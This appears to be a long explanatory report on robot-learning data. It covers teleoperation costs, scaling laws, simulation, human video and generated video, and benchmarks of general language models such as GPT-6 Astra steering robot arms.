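Paxton's rough guess for a real fleet suggests that $100 an hour is a low estimate. Running 1,000 humanoids for a year to collect varied data would be "likely a billion-dollar project", or $114 per robot-hour if the robots run nonstop. If only a tenth of that time yields useful data, as Paxton assumes elsewhere in the same calculation, a useful hour costs about $1,140 and the full 750 million hours cost more than $850 billion.

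The robot accounts for little of this cost. If an $8,000 station like those used for ABC-130K lasts for 4,000 hours of recording (a figure made up for illustration), the hardware costs $2 an hour. A $30,000 robot with the same lifetime costs $7.50 an hour. The rest would go on operators, supervisors, premises, tidying up between attempts, and useless recordings. These hourly costs don't fall much with volume, because each additional hour of data takes another hour of somebody's time, whereas copying another page of text costs almost nothing.

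A large company could afford smaller collections. Recording ABC-130K again would cost about $355,000 at the lower rate and $4 million at the higher one, and a million hours would cost between $100 million and $1.1 billion. If volume were all that mattered, the richest developers could buy much of the data they lack.

The thousandth recording of a towel on the same table adds very little. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. It also summarises a study in which robots that each learned a single task did better in unfamiliar places when they had trained in more places and with more objects. Extra demonstrations in the same conditions soon stopped helping. A buyer of robot data therefore has to pay for new places and objects as well as for more hours of recording.

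Robot data also has to cover an enormous number of situations. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Paxton counts 18 numbers to describe the pose of a mobile robot with two arms, and six more for the position and orientation of each object. If each number can take ten values, one object gives 10²⁴ combinations and ten objects give 10⁷⁸, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. Most of these combinations are useless or impossible, and a good model fills in the gaps between examples. But nobody has a list of the combinations that matter, so choosing what to record takes skill.

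The quality of robot data can matter more than the quantity. Allshire and colleagues tried to train a robot to fold a cardboard box, which their pretrained model could not do at all. Operators tend to fold boxes in different ways, which makes their recordings hard to learn from, so the team collected ten more hours under a stricter procedure. After training on this data, the robot scored only 24%. It seemed to have learned the overall task but couldn't make the small corrections that the cardboard required.

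The team then let the robot work, took over whenever it struggled, and trained the model on the resulting data. Each round produced only 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Human corrections made up about 30% of it in the first round and about 15% in the second. The team describes these corrections as crucial to good performance. An hour full of corrections may be worth many hours of routine folding, a difference that a flat hourly price doesn't reflect.

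### What more data buys

Developers of language models could justify spending more on data because they could forecast the return. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to the amount of data, computation or parameters. For data, it usually takes the form of a power law:

*error = (A ÷ D)^α + E*

*D* is the amount of data, *A* is a constant, and *E* is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponent α determines how quickly error falls as data increases. Halving the part of the error that data can remove takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is a very large multiple when α is small.

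In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers and found that only 13% contained experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three measurements, using the share of failed attempts as the error. The median exponent for data was 0.217, which means that halving the error takes about 24 times as much data.

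The average exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones, so halving the error would take six times as much data for familiar tasks and almost 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones. The 90-fold estimate is uncertain because it rests on 27 experiments, and it fell to about 25-fold when Sartor and Thompson dropped those that fitted the curve badly. Even so, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is consistent with the drop in success that Physical Intelligence saw when it moved π0.7 from familiar to unfamiliar tasks.

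Sartor and Thompson found it promising that these exponents are larger than the 0.076 reported for language models. The comparison is weak, because the language exponent is for predicting the next token, while theirs are for completing robot tasks. Within robotics, going from 70% success, the median for the best results in their sample, to 99% means cutting the failure rate 30-fold. At the median exponent, this takes over six million times as much data. Nobody could collect that much, so reaching 99% has to depend on something else, such as a narrower task, better methods or, as with GEN-1, very broad pretraining.

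Their analysis is now mainly of historical interest. The typical experiment varied the amount of data only tenfold, often with two or three measurements. *Physical AI* notes that some language-model trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Newer studies have extended the range of dataset sizes tested. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady gains on 25 tasks as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three types of robot. In *UniWAM* (2026), average task completion in unfamiliar conditions rose from 35% with 250 hours of robot data to 67% with 5,000 hours.

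The widest of these tests of actual success is in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026). Its team trained four versions of a world action model and gave each of them 100 tasks. On one of the two robots used, the results were:

| Training data (hours) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

Performance showed no sign of levelling off, and it improved in 19 of the 20 groups of skills. The exception was working a zip, which failed in all 240 trials on the two robots. Data from elsewhere also helped. On the second robot, the largest model flipped objects successfully 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of that robot's own recordings of the skill. But failures fell slowly, from 83% to 56% with a hundredfold increase in data. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, they would have fallen to about 31%.

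Tasks that demand more precision need more data, which raises the cost further. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports experiments on inserting a peg, stacking a block and rolling a ball. The logarithm of the data required rose linearly with 1 ÷ (P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a constant for the task. For example, if c were zero and reducing the permitted error from 4 mm to 2 mm took ten times as much data, reducing it from 2 mm to 1 mm would take a further hundred times as much. This would help explain why robots can tidy toys long before they can assemble electronics.

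Some of the neatest curves describe how well models predict, rather than how often robots succeed at tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) measured how well small world models predicted what would happen next as training computation increased. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters forecast the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion very closely. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a power law that links the amount of pretraining data to the error in predicting the next movement. The company uses this law to estimate how much more data a customer's task will need.

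Whether such curves predict useful work depends on the measure. *UniWAM* found that error on held-out data fell as success on real robots rose. Allshire and colleagues found no significant link between the same kind of measure and real performance, and in one case the error rose while the robot improved. In their tests, the difference between predicted and actual movements tracked performance better. Generalist's curve uses a similar measure, which is encouraging, but that measure can't replace counting finished jobs.

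Based on its 270,000 hours of data, Generalist announced that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The claim is reasonable if it means that a company can now gather enough recordings of people to see steady improvement. But Generalist nearly doubled its dataset within about five months, so it evidently still thought more data was worth collecting.

### Computers waiting for data

In 2025, robot developers were using less computing power than they could afford, as we would expect if data were the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for robotic manipulation were typically trained with about 1% of the computation used for frontier models in other fields. It collected 26 models that had handled objects in the real world, fitted a trend to the largest ones, and compared it with the trend for frontier models as of 6 August 2025.

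Even less computation went into robotics itself. Epoch AI counted all the training of any parameters that affect the robot's actions, so its total for RT-2 includes training the vision-language model that Google built it on. The largest robot-specific training effort, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ operations. Training Grok 4, a language model of the same period, took 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

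Google and Nvidia build both kinds of model, so the gap is hardly due to a lack of chips. Epoch AI suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints keep developers from using more computation effectively, and that robots could improve quickly if those limits eased. Its case for data scarcity is a judgement based on conversations with experts and public statements, not a measurement. Its estimates of computation are also rough, and it left out some models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their computation closely enough.

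The 1% figure may also soon be out of date. When GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm, Epoch AI's counting rule would include all the computation that went into the language model, which would close most of the gap without any new robot data.

### Can working robots supply the data?

Robots at work could record data all day, but nobody employs a robot that can't do the job, and teaching it the job takes data. Deepak Pathak, who runs Skild AI, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem".

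Many developers hope that deployed robots will produce data that improves them, so that they can be used for more work and produce more data. Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that the cost of robot data will then fall rapidly because revenue from the robots' work will subsidise it. For example, if a robot costs $25 an hour to run and earns $20, its owner gets an hour of data for $5, a twentieth of the $100 assumed for teleoperation.

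To collect data from robots while they do useful work, Goldberg proposes starting with a narrow job and using conventional engineering for what the model can't do. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, builds package-sorting machines that combine learned models with hand-written methods for planning movements. The machines do the same task with varied packages. A few times an hour a machine drops one, and a person helps. Over four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. According to Goldberg, the data improved the sorting and helped Ambi move on to stacking packages, a very different job. Waymo's robotaxis have improved in the same way.

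Paxton is sceptical that this will produce general-purpose robots. Customers expect a robot to succeed at least 97% of the time, and often expect 99.9%. The easiest way to reach that rate is to restrict the job to the same parts in the same place, but recordings of such a job contain little that helps with the next one. Failures would be more instructive, but they become rarer as the robot improves. Xiaomi took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at fitting a nut from 90.2% to 98%.

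DYNA's robot folded 200,000 towels at a 99% pass rate, which produced about 2,000 recordings of failures and 198,000 recordings of something the robot could already do. The failures may be very useful to a towel-folding company, but they contain no information about loading a dishwasher.

Ambi's step from sorting to stacking shows that data from one job can help with another. Ambi has 20 times as many hours of data as Physical Intelligence used for π0, but the MIT announcement says only that this data closes the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills". No one has shown what a general model would gain from it.

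The corrections in the box-folding experiment were so useful because the robot often got stuck, and few customers would keep a robot like that. Laboratories can tolerate one, but they have to pay for every hour it runs. *Teach and Grow* adds that existing scaling laws don't describe robots that keep learning on the job, so nobody can yet forecast how quickly deployed robots would improve from the data they collect.

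Paxton sees homes as the most promising exception, because robots constantly meet new situations there. When a household robot fails, 1X and Weave Robotics can have a remote operator take over, which finishes the job and records a correction. Paxton calls this an "excruciating" way to collect the right data. But he expects the growing number of robots to solve the problem eventually, if they do varied work and their owners share the recordings. So far, owners share little. Even Nvidia released only 100,000 of its 1 million hours of data in November.

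## Substitutes for robot data: simulation, human video and wearable devices

Every hour of teleoperation ties up a robot and an operator, so developers have looked for data that doesn't require a physical robot. Sources include simulated robots, videos of people at work, movements captured by gloves or handheld grippers, and AI-generated video. Each lacks something that a teleoperated robot would record, and developers have to make up for it with software or a smaller amount of real robot data.

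### Why trial and error works for walking

In March 2025 Figure described how its humanoid had learned to walk. Engineers built a copy of the robot in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide, and had the copy try to walk millions of times. The software scored each attempt, and training made the high-scoring movements more likely, a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning. Figure said it obtained years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that the physical robot could walk using the resulting model. Understanding AI reports that basically every company building humanoids now teaches walking this way.

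Walking suits the method because a program can rank even bad attempts. A robot that stays upright for two seconds has done better than one that falls after one, so the model gets useful feedback from the start. The physics is also fairly simple, since most of the contact is between hard feet and the ground. Engineers simulate thousands of different terrains so that a real floor is like another variation of the terrain the model trained on.

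Hammering a nail is much harder to learn by trial and error. Suppose the robot has to touch the hammer, grip it, lift it, aim it and strike the nail, and random movement gets it through each stage once in 100 tries (an invented figure). It will then complete the whole task once in 10 billion attempts. A million attempts will almost certainly produce no successes for reinforcement learning to learn from.

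One remedy is reward shaping, which gives the robot points for partial progress, such as touching the hammer or picking it up. In the invented example, the robot would earn its first points after about 100 tries. But someone has to design a point system for every task, these systems transfer poorly to other tasks, and the robot may still learn a bad technique. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot could not learn to hammer when it earned a reward only for completing the task. With shaped rewards, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and handled the hammer better. Trial and error therefore works best on a robot that already has some competence, and demonstrations are one of the best ways to provide it.

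The robot's awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, because the simulator did not model friction perfectly. Developers call this drop in performance from simulation to the physical world the sim-to-real gap. Soft materials make the gap wider. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid object such as a mug, but a towel can bend anywhere, so the simulator has to approximate it with many connected points. A small error in how the fabric slides can then leave a fold in the wrong place.

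### Simulated demonstrations

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, avoided the problem of rare rewards by having their model imitate simulated demonstrations. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how they produced them:

1. The software loads an indoor scene and adds objects for the task.
2. It varies the lighting, surface textures, friction, weights and camera positions at random.
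3. A hand-written planner tries out grasps until it finds one that works, and then completes the task. It has an easier job than the model, because the simulator knows exactly where every object is.
4. The software records the camera images and the arm's movements. It includes failures and the retries that follow, so that the model also learns to recover.

Understanding AI reports that the dataset has 5,704 hours of demonstrations in 94,200 simulated environments. It contains 1.7 million demonstrations, averaging about 12 seconds each. Generating them takes computing time instead of paid labour, although people still have to build the scenes and write the planners.

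The team then tested its main model, trained without real robot data, on a real robot arm. In 120 trials across four settings, it picked up objects and put them in the right place 79.2% of the time. A version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

*MolmoB0T* attributes the lead to the data, but its own comparison only partly supports this. When the researchers trained a model with the older π0's design on the same simulated data, it scored 46.5%, so much of the lead over π0.5 must come from the new model's design. But the π0-style model still did much better than the original π0, which had the same design but was trained on real data. This shows that simulated demonstrations can at least match real ones for picking up and placing rigid objects.

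The results for doors were weaker. A model trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials. On a real robot, it gripped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only nine real-robot trials and hardware faults disrupted them.

Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, told Understanding AI that the team had bet on "large amounts of diversity in simulation" to overcome the sim-to-real gap. The team's tests support only part of this idea. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 made the robot better at picking things up, but adding more kinds of object soon stopped helping on the real robot, and adding more environments had little effect. With training data from real robots, by contrast, new places and objects had helped more than extra demonstrations. The difference may arise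 because the model's vision component had already been trained on a huge variety of images. The real-world tests also used only 30 trials per version, too few to detect a moderate improvement.

The team limited the study to rigid objects and objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers, because simulators represent these accurately enough. Inserting parts, handling cloth, rope or food, and pouring liquids remained open problems. Simulators have since improved. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Nvidia's robot-training software could now simulate cables and cloth, and reported that the company MicroAGI was using it to train an arm to swap Ethernet cables. AI agents set up the simulations for that project. However, a simulated cable is useful for training only if it bends and catches like a real one.

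Skild AI is the most prominent company to rely on simulation. In July 2025 it described real-world data collection as slow and prohibitively expensive, and presented large-scale simulation and human video as the alternative. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, argues that a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated environments and robot bodies will also adapt to real ones. His best evidence is a four-legged robot that kept walking after engineers sawed its legs in half. Its model had trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator. The robot's adaptation is impressive, but the test covered only walking, which was already the easier case.

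Skild's S1 model, released in August 2026, does handle objects. Pathak explains in Wessling (2026), *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that a user adds a video of a person doing a task to the model's prompt and the robot follows it. Van Weelie (2026), in *Skild AI launches S1*, gives a success rate of 66% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for an equivalent model that received written instructions. Skild has published no paper, and the meaning of the 66% depends on whether it counts whole tasks or single steps. A robot that finishes 66% of 20-step tasks gets each step right about 98% of the time, whereas one that gets only 66% of steps right would almost never finish such a task. Skild also uses human video, so the result can't show how much simulation contributed.

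Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed do not share Krishna's and Pathak's optimism about simulation. They have good reason for doubt, because the strongest published evidence on handling objects covers rigid objects on a table, while much of the work that robots can't yet do involves cables, clothes and food.

### From a human hand to a robot hand

Video of people working shows real cloth and friction, and people can record it while they do other jobs. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robot developers. Understanding AI suspects the offer may have been a gimmick, but it illustrates how the cost of video depends on who pays for the work. If a cleaner costs $30 an hour (an invented figure), an hour of video costs $30 plus processing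 when the cleaning is free, but little more than the processing when the customer pays as usual.

The difficulty is that a video contains no robot commands. Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia and two universities worked out substitute commands from egocentric video, filmed from a camera on the head or body. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe four steps:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved, so that it can separate the movement of the hand from the movement of the head.
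2. A second program locates 21 points on the hand in every frame, including the wrist.
3. The wrist's movement becomes the command for the robot's arm. The software measures it from the wrist's pose at the start of each short sequence, so it doesn't matter where in the room the person is standing.
4. For the fingers, the software searches for joint angles that reproduce the person's hand position as closely as possible without exceeding the limits of the robot hand, which has 22 movable joints.

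If *W₀* is the wrist's position and orientation at the start and *Wₜ* is its pose at time *t*, the arm command is

*ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ × Wₜ*

A person has no robot joints to read, so the model receives a placeholder where a robot would report its joint positions.

When the team trained a version on wrist movements alone, without the finger angles, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. A version that predicted fingertip positions did better on some tasks, but small errors led to joint positions that no hand could adopt.

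The training data came to 20,854 hours in 9,869 places, including homes, flower shops and repair workshops. Most of the hand positions were rough estimates from ordinary video. To add some precise data, the team included 829 hours from the dataset introduced in *EgoDex* (2025). For that dataset, people wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset recorded 338,000 demonstrations of 194 tabletop tasks while the headset tracked every finger joint.

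To measure the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of their model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it, then trained each version on the same robot demonstrations. They tested them on five delicate tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, a gain of 0.09 to 0.10 for each doubling of the data, with no sign of levelling off. The score includes partial credit (picking up a single card earned 0.5 in the card task), so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

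The error in predicting hand movements fell just as steadily. The fitted line was

*error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)*

The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but *D* presumably means thousands of hours, because otherwise the error would turn negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for this measure. On that reading, the error fell from 0.024 to about 0.015, and each doubling of the data removed another 0.002. The line would still reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as open questions how far this trend continues and how much of the gain depends on using such a humanlike robot hand. The EgoScale team did get large gains on a three-fingered hand, but only after including some data from that robot in the training.

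*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), a separate study with tighter controls, compared five versions of a model trained on between 0 and 7,831 hours of egocentric video. All five used the same robot data, simulated data and number of training steps. Success on four real tasks improved with every increase in video, so extra robot data or longer training can't explain the gains.

Both teams used some robot data. For their full method, Zheng and colleagues recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tasks in matching scenes, with cameras in the same positions. After this extra training, the robot could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with an 88% success rate. The success rate for unscrewing water bottles was 55%. Versions that lacked either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed. The few hours of robot data were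 much more useful than they would have been alone, because the model had already learned a great deal about how hands move.

Developers can also use ordinary internet video without tracking hands. In one method, the model compares two successive frames and compresses the change into a code, known as a latent action. A smaller amount of robot data then links these codes to real commands. Li's *Robotics has a scaling law* describes LAPA, which learned from video in this way and beat a model trained on real robot actions at following instructions and handling unfamiliar objects. But LAPA missed its grasp more often, apparently because it had learned to recognise the task better than to carry out the movements.

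### GR00T 2

Nvidia took human video much further with GR00T 2, a world action model that it announced in November 2026. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, reports the training mix from Nvidia's figures:

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video of people | about 403,000 | 92% |
| Demonstrations with handheld grippers | 10,000 | 2% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% |

By comparison, Nvidia used about 32,000 hours of real robot and human data and 8,000 hours of simulation for GR00T 1.7. Human video dominates the new mix, but Nvidia also used more than six times as much teleoperation data as the largest open dataset contains. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the teleoperation data alone would cost $2.35 million.

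In a controlled comparison, Nvidia increased the amount of human video and measured the model's progress on 72 tasks with real robots. Average progress rose from 50% to 70%. Progress includes partly completed tasks, so the share of tasks finished may be lower. Human video also helped in *EgoScale*, which tested only five tasks.

Nvidia also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the test robot had never done. Average success depended strongly on how many demonstrations the robot received:

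| Robot demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

Docca adds that, without demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The tasks were new to that robot, but similar ones may have appeared in the human video or in data from other robots. These figures therefore measure how well skills transfer to the robot, not how well it handles tasks absent from all its training data.

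The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, which would cost less than $5 at $100 an hour. The extra training took about half an hour on a single graphics card. Generalist's GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot time per task, though on different tasks. If GR00T 2's results hold up outside Nvidia's tests, a shortage of demonstrations will no longer be the main obstacle to teaching a robot a simple new job. But a 95% success rate is still below what most commercial customers expect.

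A second model can correct some of the remaining failures. Robots assembling three kinds of toy succeeded in 97–98% of attempts when a reasoning model checked the work and triggered corrections, compared with 71–84% for GR00T 2 alone. 易 cautions that neither GR00T 2 nor its competitors have been shown to run reliably for long periods in complex industrial settings.

### Grippers, gloves and exoskeletons

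Wearable and handheld devices record movements that are easier for a robot to copy than those in a video. For example, a person can do the job using a handheld copy of the robot's gripper, usually with a camera attached. The device records where the gripper went and how far it opened, so the software only has to calculate which joint angles would take the robot's arm along the same path. However, the person can't use their fingers to handle objects, and some of the movements may be out of the robot's reach.

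Gloves measure the angles of the finger joints directly, so they capture finger movements even when an object hides the hand from the camera. Zheng and colleagues used gloves and wrist trackers for the 50 hours of human recordings that they matched to their robot. An exoskeleton, a frame worn on the body, forces the person to move in a robot-like way. This makes the recording easier to transfer to a robot, but the person works more slowly and less naturally, which removes part of the advantage over teleoperation.

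These devices avoid the cost of the robot but not the cost of the person, so the total rises in proportion to the amount of data, as *MolmoB0T* points out for handheld grippers. Generalist has half a million hours of data from people wearing sensors. If wages, equipment and checking came to $30 an hour (an invented figure), that data would cost $15 million. The same amount of teleoperation would cost $50 million at $100 an hour.

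The best result with wearable devices is still GEN-1's rise from 19% to 99%, which came from pretraining on recordings of people wearing sensors. GR00T 2 provides a more direct test of transfer from handheld grippers. A robot arm that learned to assemble a toy truck only from handheld-gripper demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. In another test, a robot that learned only from human demonstrations succeeded 65% of the time at placing and wetting the filter paper in a laboratory funnel. Nvidia needed no robot recordings of either task, but the model still needed general movement data to suit the robot's body.

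### Training on generated video

A world model can also produce the training video. In Nvidia's DreamGen method, developers first train a video generator on recordings of the target robot, so that it learns how the robot looks and moves. They then give it a picture of a scene and a written instruction, and it generates a video of the robot doing the task. A second model estimates which movements would produce the changes from frame to frame. The developers train the robot's model on the video and the estimated movements as if they were recordings of a real robot.

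According to Li, a humanoid whose teleoperated data covered a single pick-and-place job learned 22 new behaviours from such videos. Its success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of generated examples. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.5, a 2025 model, partly on DreamGen data for 12 new kinds of action, and describes the results as "non-trivial". The model's predecessor mostly repeated actions it already knew. NVIDIA says in *R²D²*, an overview of its robotics research, that the synthetic data let it develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, instead of the months that collecting data by hand would have taken.

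Generated data is quick to produce, but the computing costs money. For GR00T N1, Nvidia used 105,000 hours of graphics-processor time to generate about 827 hours of video, or about 127 processor hours for each hour of video. If a processor cost $1 an hour to rent (an assumed price), an hour of generated video would cost $127, compared with $100 for an hour of teleoperation. At that price, the advantages of generated video would be speed and variety, since a developer can run thousands of processors at once and generate scenes that nobody has built. The cost will also fall as generators become more efficient.

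A more serious weakness is that the generator learns how events look and has no separate check on whether they are physically possible. Li's example is a video of a robot folding a shirt in which the cloth creases in ways no real fabric would. A model trained on this video learns a movement that may fail on a real shirt. A physics simulator at least enforces its own rules about collisions, while objects in a generated video can pass through each other.

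### What still needs a real robot

Video of a hand lifting a mug barely shows how hard the fingers press, but a robot needs to press with the right force to avoid dropping or breaking the mug. O'Shei says human video leaves out, among other things, the forces at the joints, the sense of touch and the limits of a particular robot's motors. Even Nvidia's million hours of human recordings, which track the head and hands, show where the hands went but do not show how hard they pushed. Pressure sensors in a glove could supply some of the missing data, but human skin grips objects differently from a robot's rubber or metal fingers.

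Teleoperation doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Potter notes that operators can't feel what the robot touches, which makes their recordings less useful for delicate work. To learn about touch, a robot needs sensors that measure it, and the operator needs some way to feel what those sensors detect.

People also make different mistakes from robots. A skilled worker rarely drops a washer or pulls a towel off the table, so a video of that worker contains few examples of how to recover. The planner in the Allen Institute's simulator retried failed grasps, but it could recover only from mistakes that the simulator produced. In the box-folding experiment by Allshire and colleagues, the most useful recordings came from people who took over when a real robot got stuck. *MolmoB0T* also acknowledges that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including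 its own failures and human interventions.

Substitutes for robot data can reduce the amount needed for a new task from hours to minutes, as they did for GR00T 2. After five demonstrations, that model still failed in one attempt in 20, and recordings of those failures can only come from the robot itself.

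## What happens when a general language model controls the robot

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can control a robot without any robot-specific training. OpenAI had promoted it for computer work, including building 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Williams says this made people wonder whether it might be good at robotics. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and its fifth attempt was strikingly good.

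### How Astra steers an arm

The software that connects a language model to a robot is called a harness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe a simple one for a simulated robot with two arms. It repeats four steps:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, pictures from three cameras (one on the robot's head and one on each wrist) and the current position of both grippers.
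2. The model estimates from the pictures where things are. It then names a target for one or both grippers: a position in metres, an orientation in degrees and how far to open.
3. Conventional software works out which joint angles would put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and plans a path. If the arm can't reach the target, the model gets an error message and nothing moves.
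4. The arm moves. The model receives new pictures and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target, for example 20 mm.

The model can make up to 100 such decisions per attempt. It has no "pick up" command, so it has to work out every approach, grip and lift. The design has no separate learned controller, unlike SayCan, and involves no further training on robot demonstrations, unlike RT-2.

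The feedback in the last step lets the model correct its errors. Zhang and colleagues altered the set-up of eight pick-up scenes that Astra had solved. Astra still succeeded in all eight with the pictures turned upside down, and in four with the coordinates reversed. With every movement shifted by about 10 cm in a random direction, it succeeded in three. A controller that did not use the results of its movements would have missed nearly every object. In one successful run with reversed coordinates, Astra wrote that it had mixed up forwards and backwards.

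### Results in simulation

RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, and it succeeded in 22.5% of the 2,100 trials. That was a higher success rate than any of the 40 specialised robot models achieved in the public ranking of 10 September. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.9% of the time with the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best specialised model at the time, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

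| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra led because it did well on tasks that are hard to understand but fairly easy to carry out. It solved an equation puzzle in 40% of trials, while no specialised model solved it. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best specialised model. In one trial, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. Astra was also given a written description of each task and its scoring stages, while the specialised models were not. Williams reports that Astra held first place only briefly.

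Some of Astra's apparent clumsiness came from the harness. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) let the model keep all its earlier pictures and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds so it could look again. They also gave it distance estimates and let it calculate 3D coordinates in code. The estimates, made from ordinary pictures, were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they still cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 trials. With all the changes, success rose to 43.3% on a smaller set of 111 trials covering the same tasks. On precision tasks, Astra's score, which includes partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 29.1, above DM0.5's 24.8. Most of the remaining failures were specific to one task, such as a slipping grasp or a plan that didn't suit the arm.

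More time also helps. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers let Astra study RoboDojo's training demonstrations in advance and then take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It succeeded in 81.9% of trials, about three times its rate under the normal limit, because it could notice a failed action and try something else. This result shows what the model can do eventually, but gives little evidence about whether it is fast enough for practical use.

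Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo. 易 compares this with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for Astra. Astra's figure is close to its score with partial credit (29.0) and well above its success rate (22.5%), so the 64.9% probably includes partial credit too. Even so, the best score under roughly normal conditions more than doubled in two months.

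A study by Nvidia tested Astra on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120. With an agent framework around it, Astra succeeded in 74.8% of tasks, more than the specialised models in the comparison. Each inference, the computation behind one decision, took 18.56 seconds on average.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues tested Astra in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). It succeeded 76.0% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, an established benchmark. The team then designed tasks with simple instructions but difficult movements, which required the gripper to shift and rotate at the same time and line up exactly. Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time on these tasks.

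### Results on real arms

Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test in which the robot-testing group Robocurve connected Astra to two real robot arms and gave it two short tasks. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Fable 5.1 did so in eight. But Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the slot, then failed over the last few millimetres. The piece must be placed almost exactly, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

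Toloka, a company that supplies AI training data, compared several ways of using Astra on a two-armed robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). In one test, the robot had to pick one of three objects by name and put it in the correct one of two containers. In 20 fixed scenes, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the arms from camera images, at about $5 per attempt. A classical system, with separate programs for finding objects and planning movements, succeeded 30% of the time.

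Astra had also written the classical system, so the test compared two uses of the same model. The classical system was good at identifying the right object, but it failed almost every time on awkward shapes such as clamps, because its code had to cover every case in advance. When Astra controlled the arms directly, it could deal with each case as it arose.

Robocurve's later study, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), compared nine general models on six RoboDojo tasks with real arms, running 20 trials of each task and allowing 40 actions per trial. The best models averaged 45–48%, counting partial progress, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 almost level. The models rarely got stuck, and usually made steady progress until they ran out of actions or did something irreversible, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

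Stacking bowls separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper held a bowl or had closed on nothing. The five stronger models checked whether they had a bowl by trying to lift it, and each finished the task in at least 70% of trials. The other four often let go of a bowl they already held, and each finished in at most 25% of trials.

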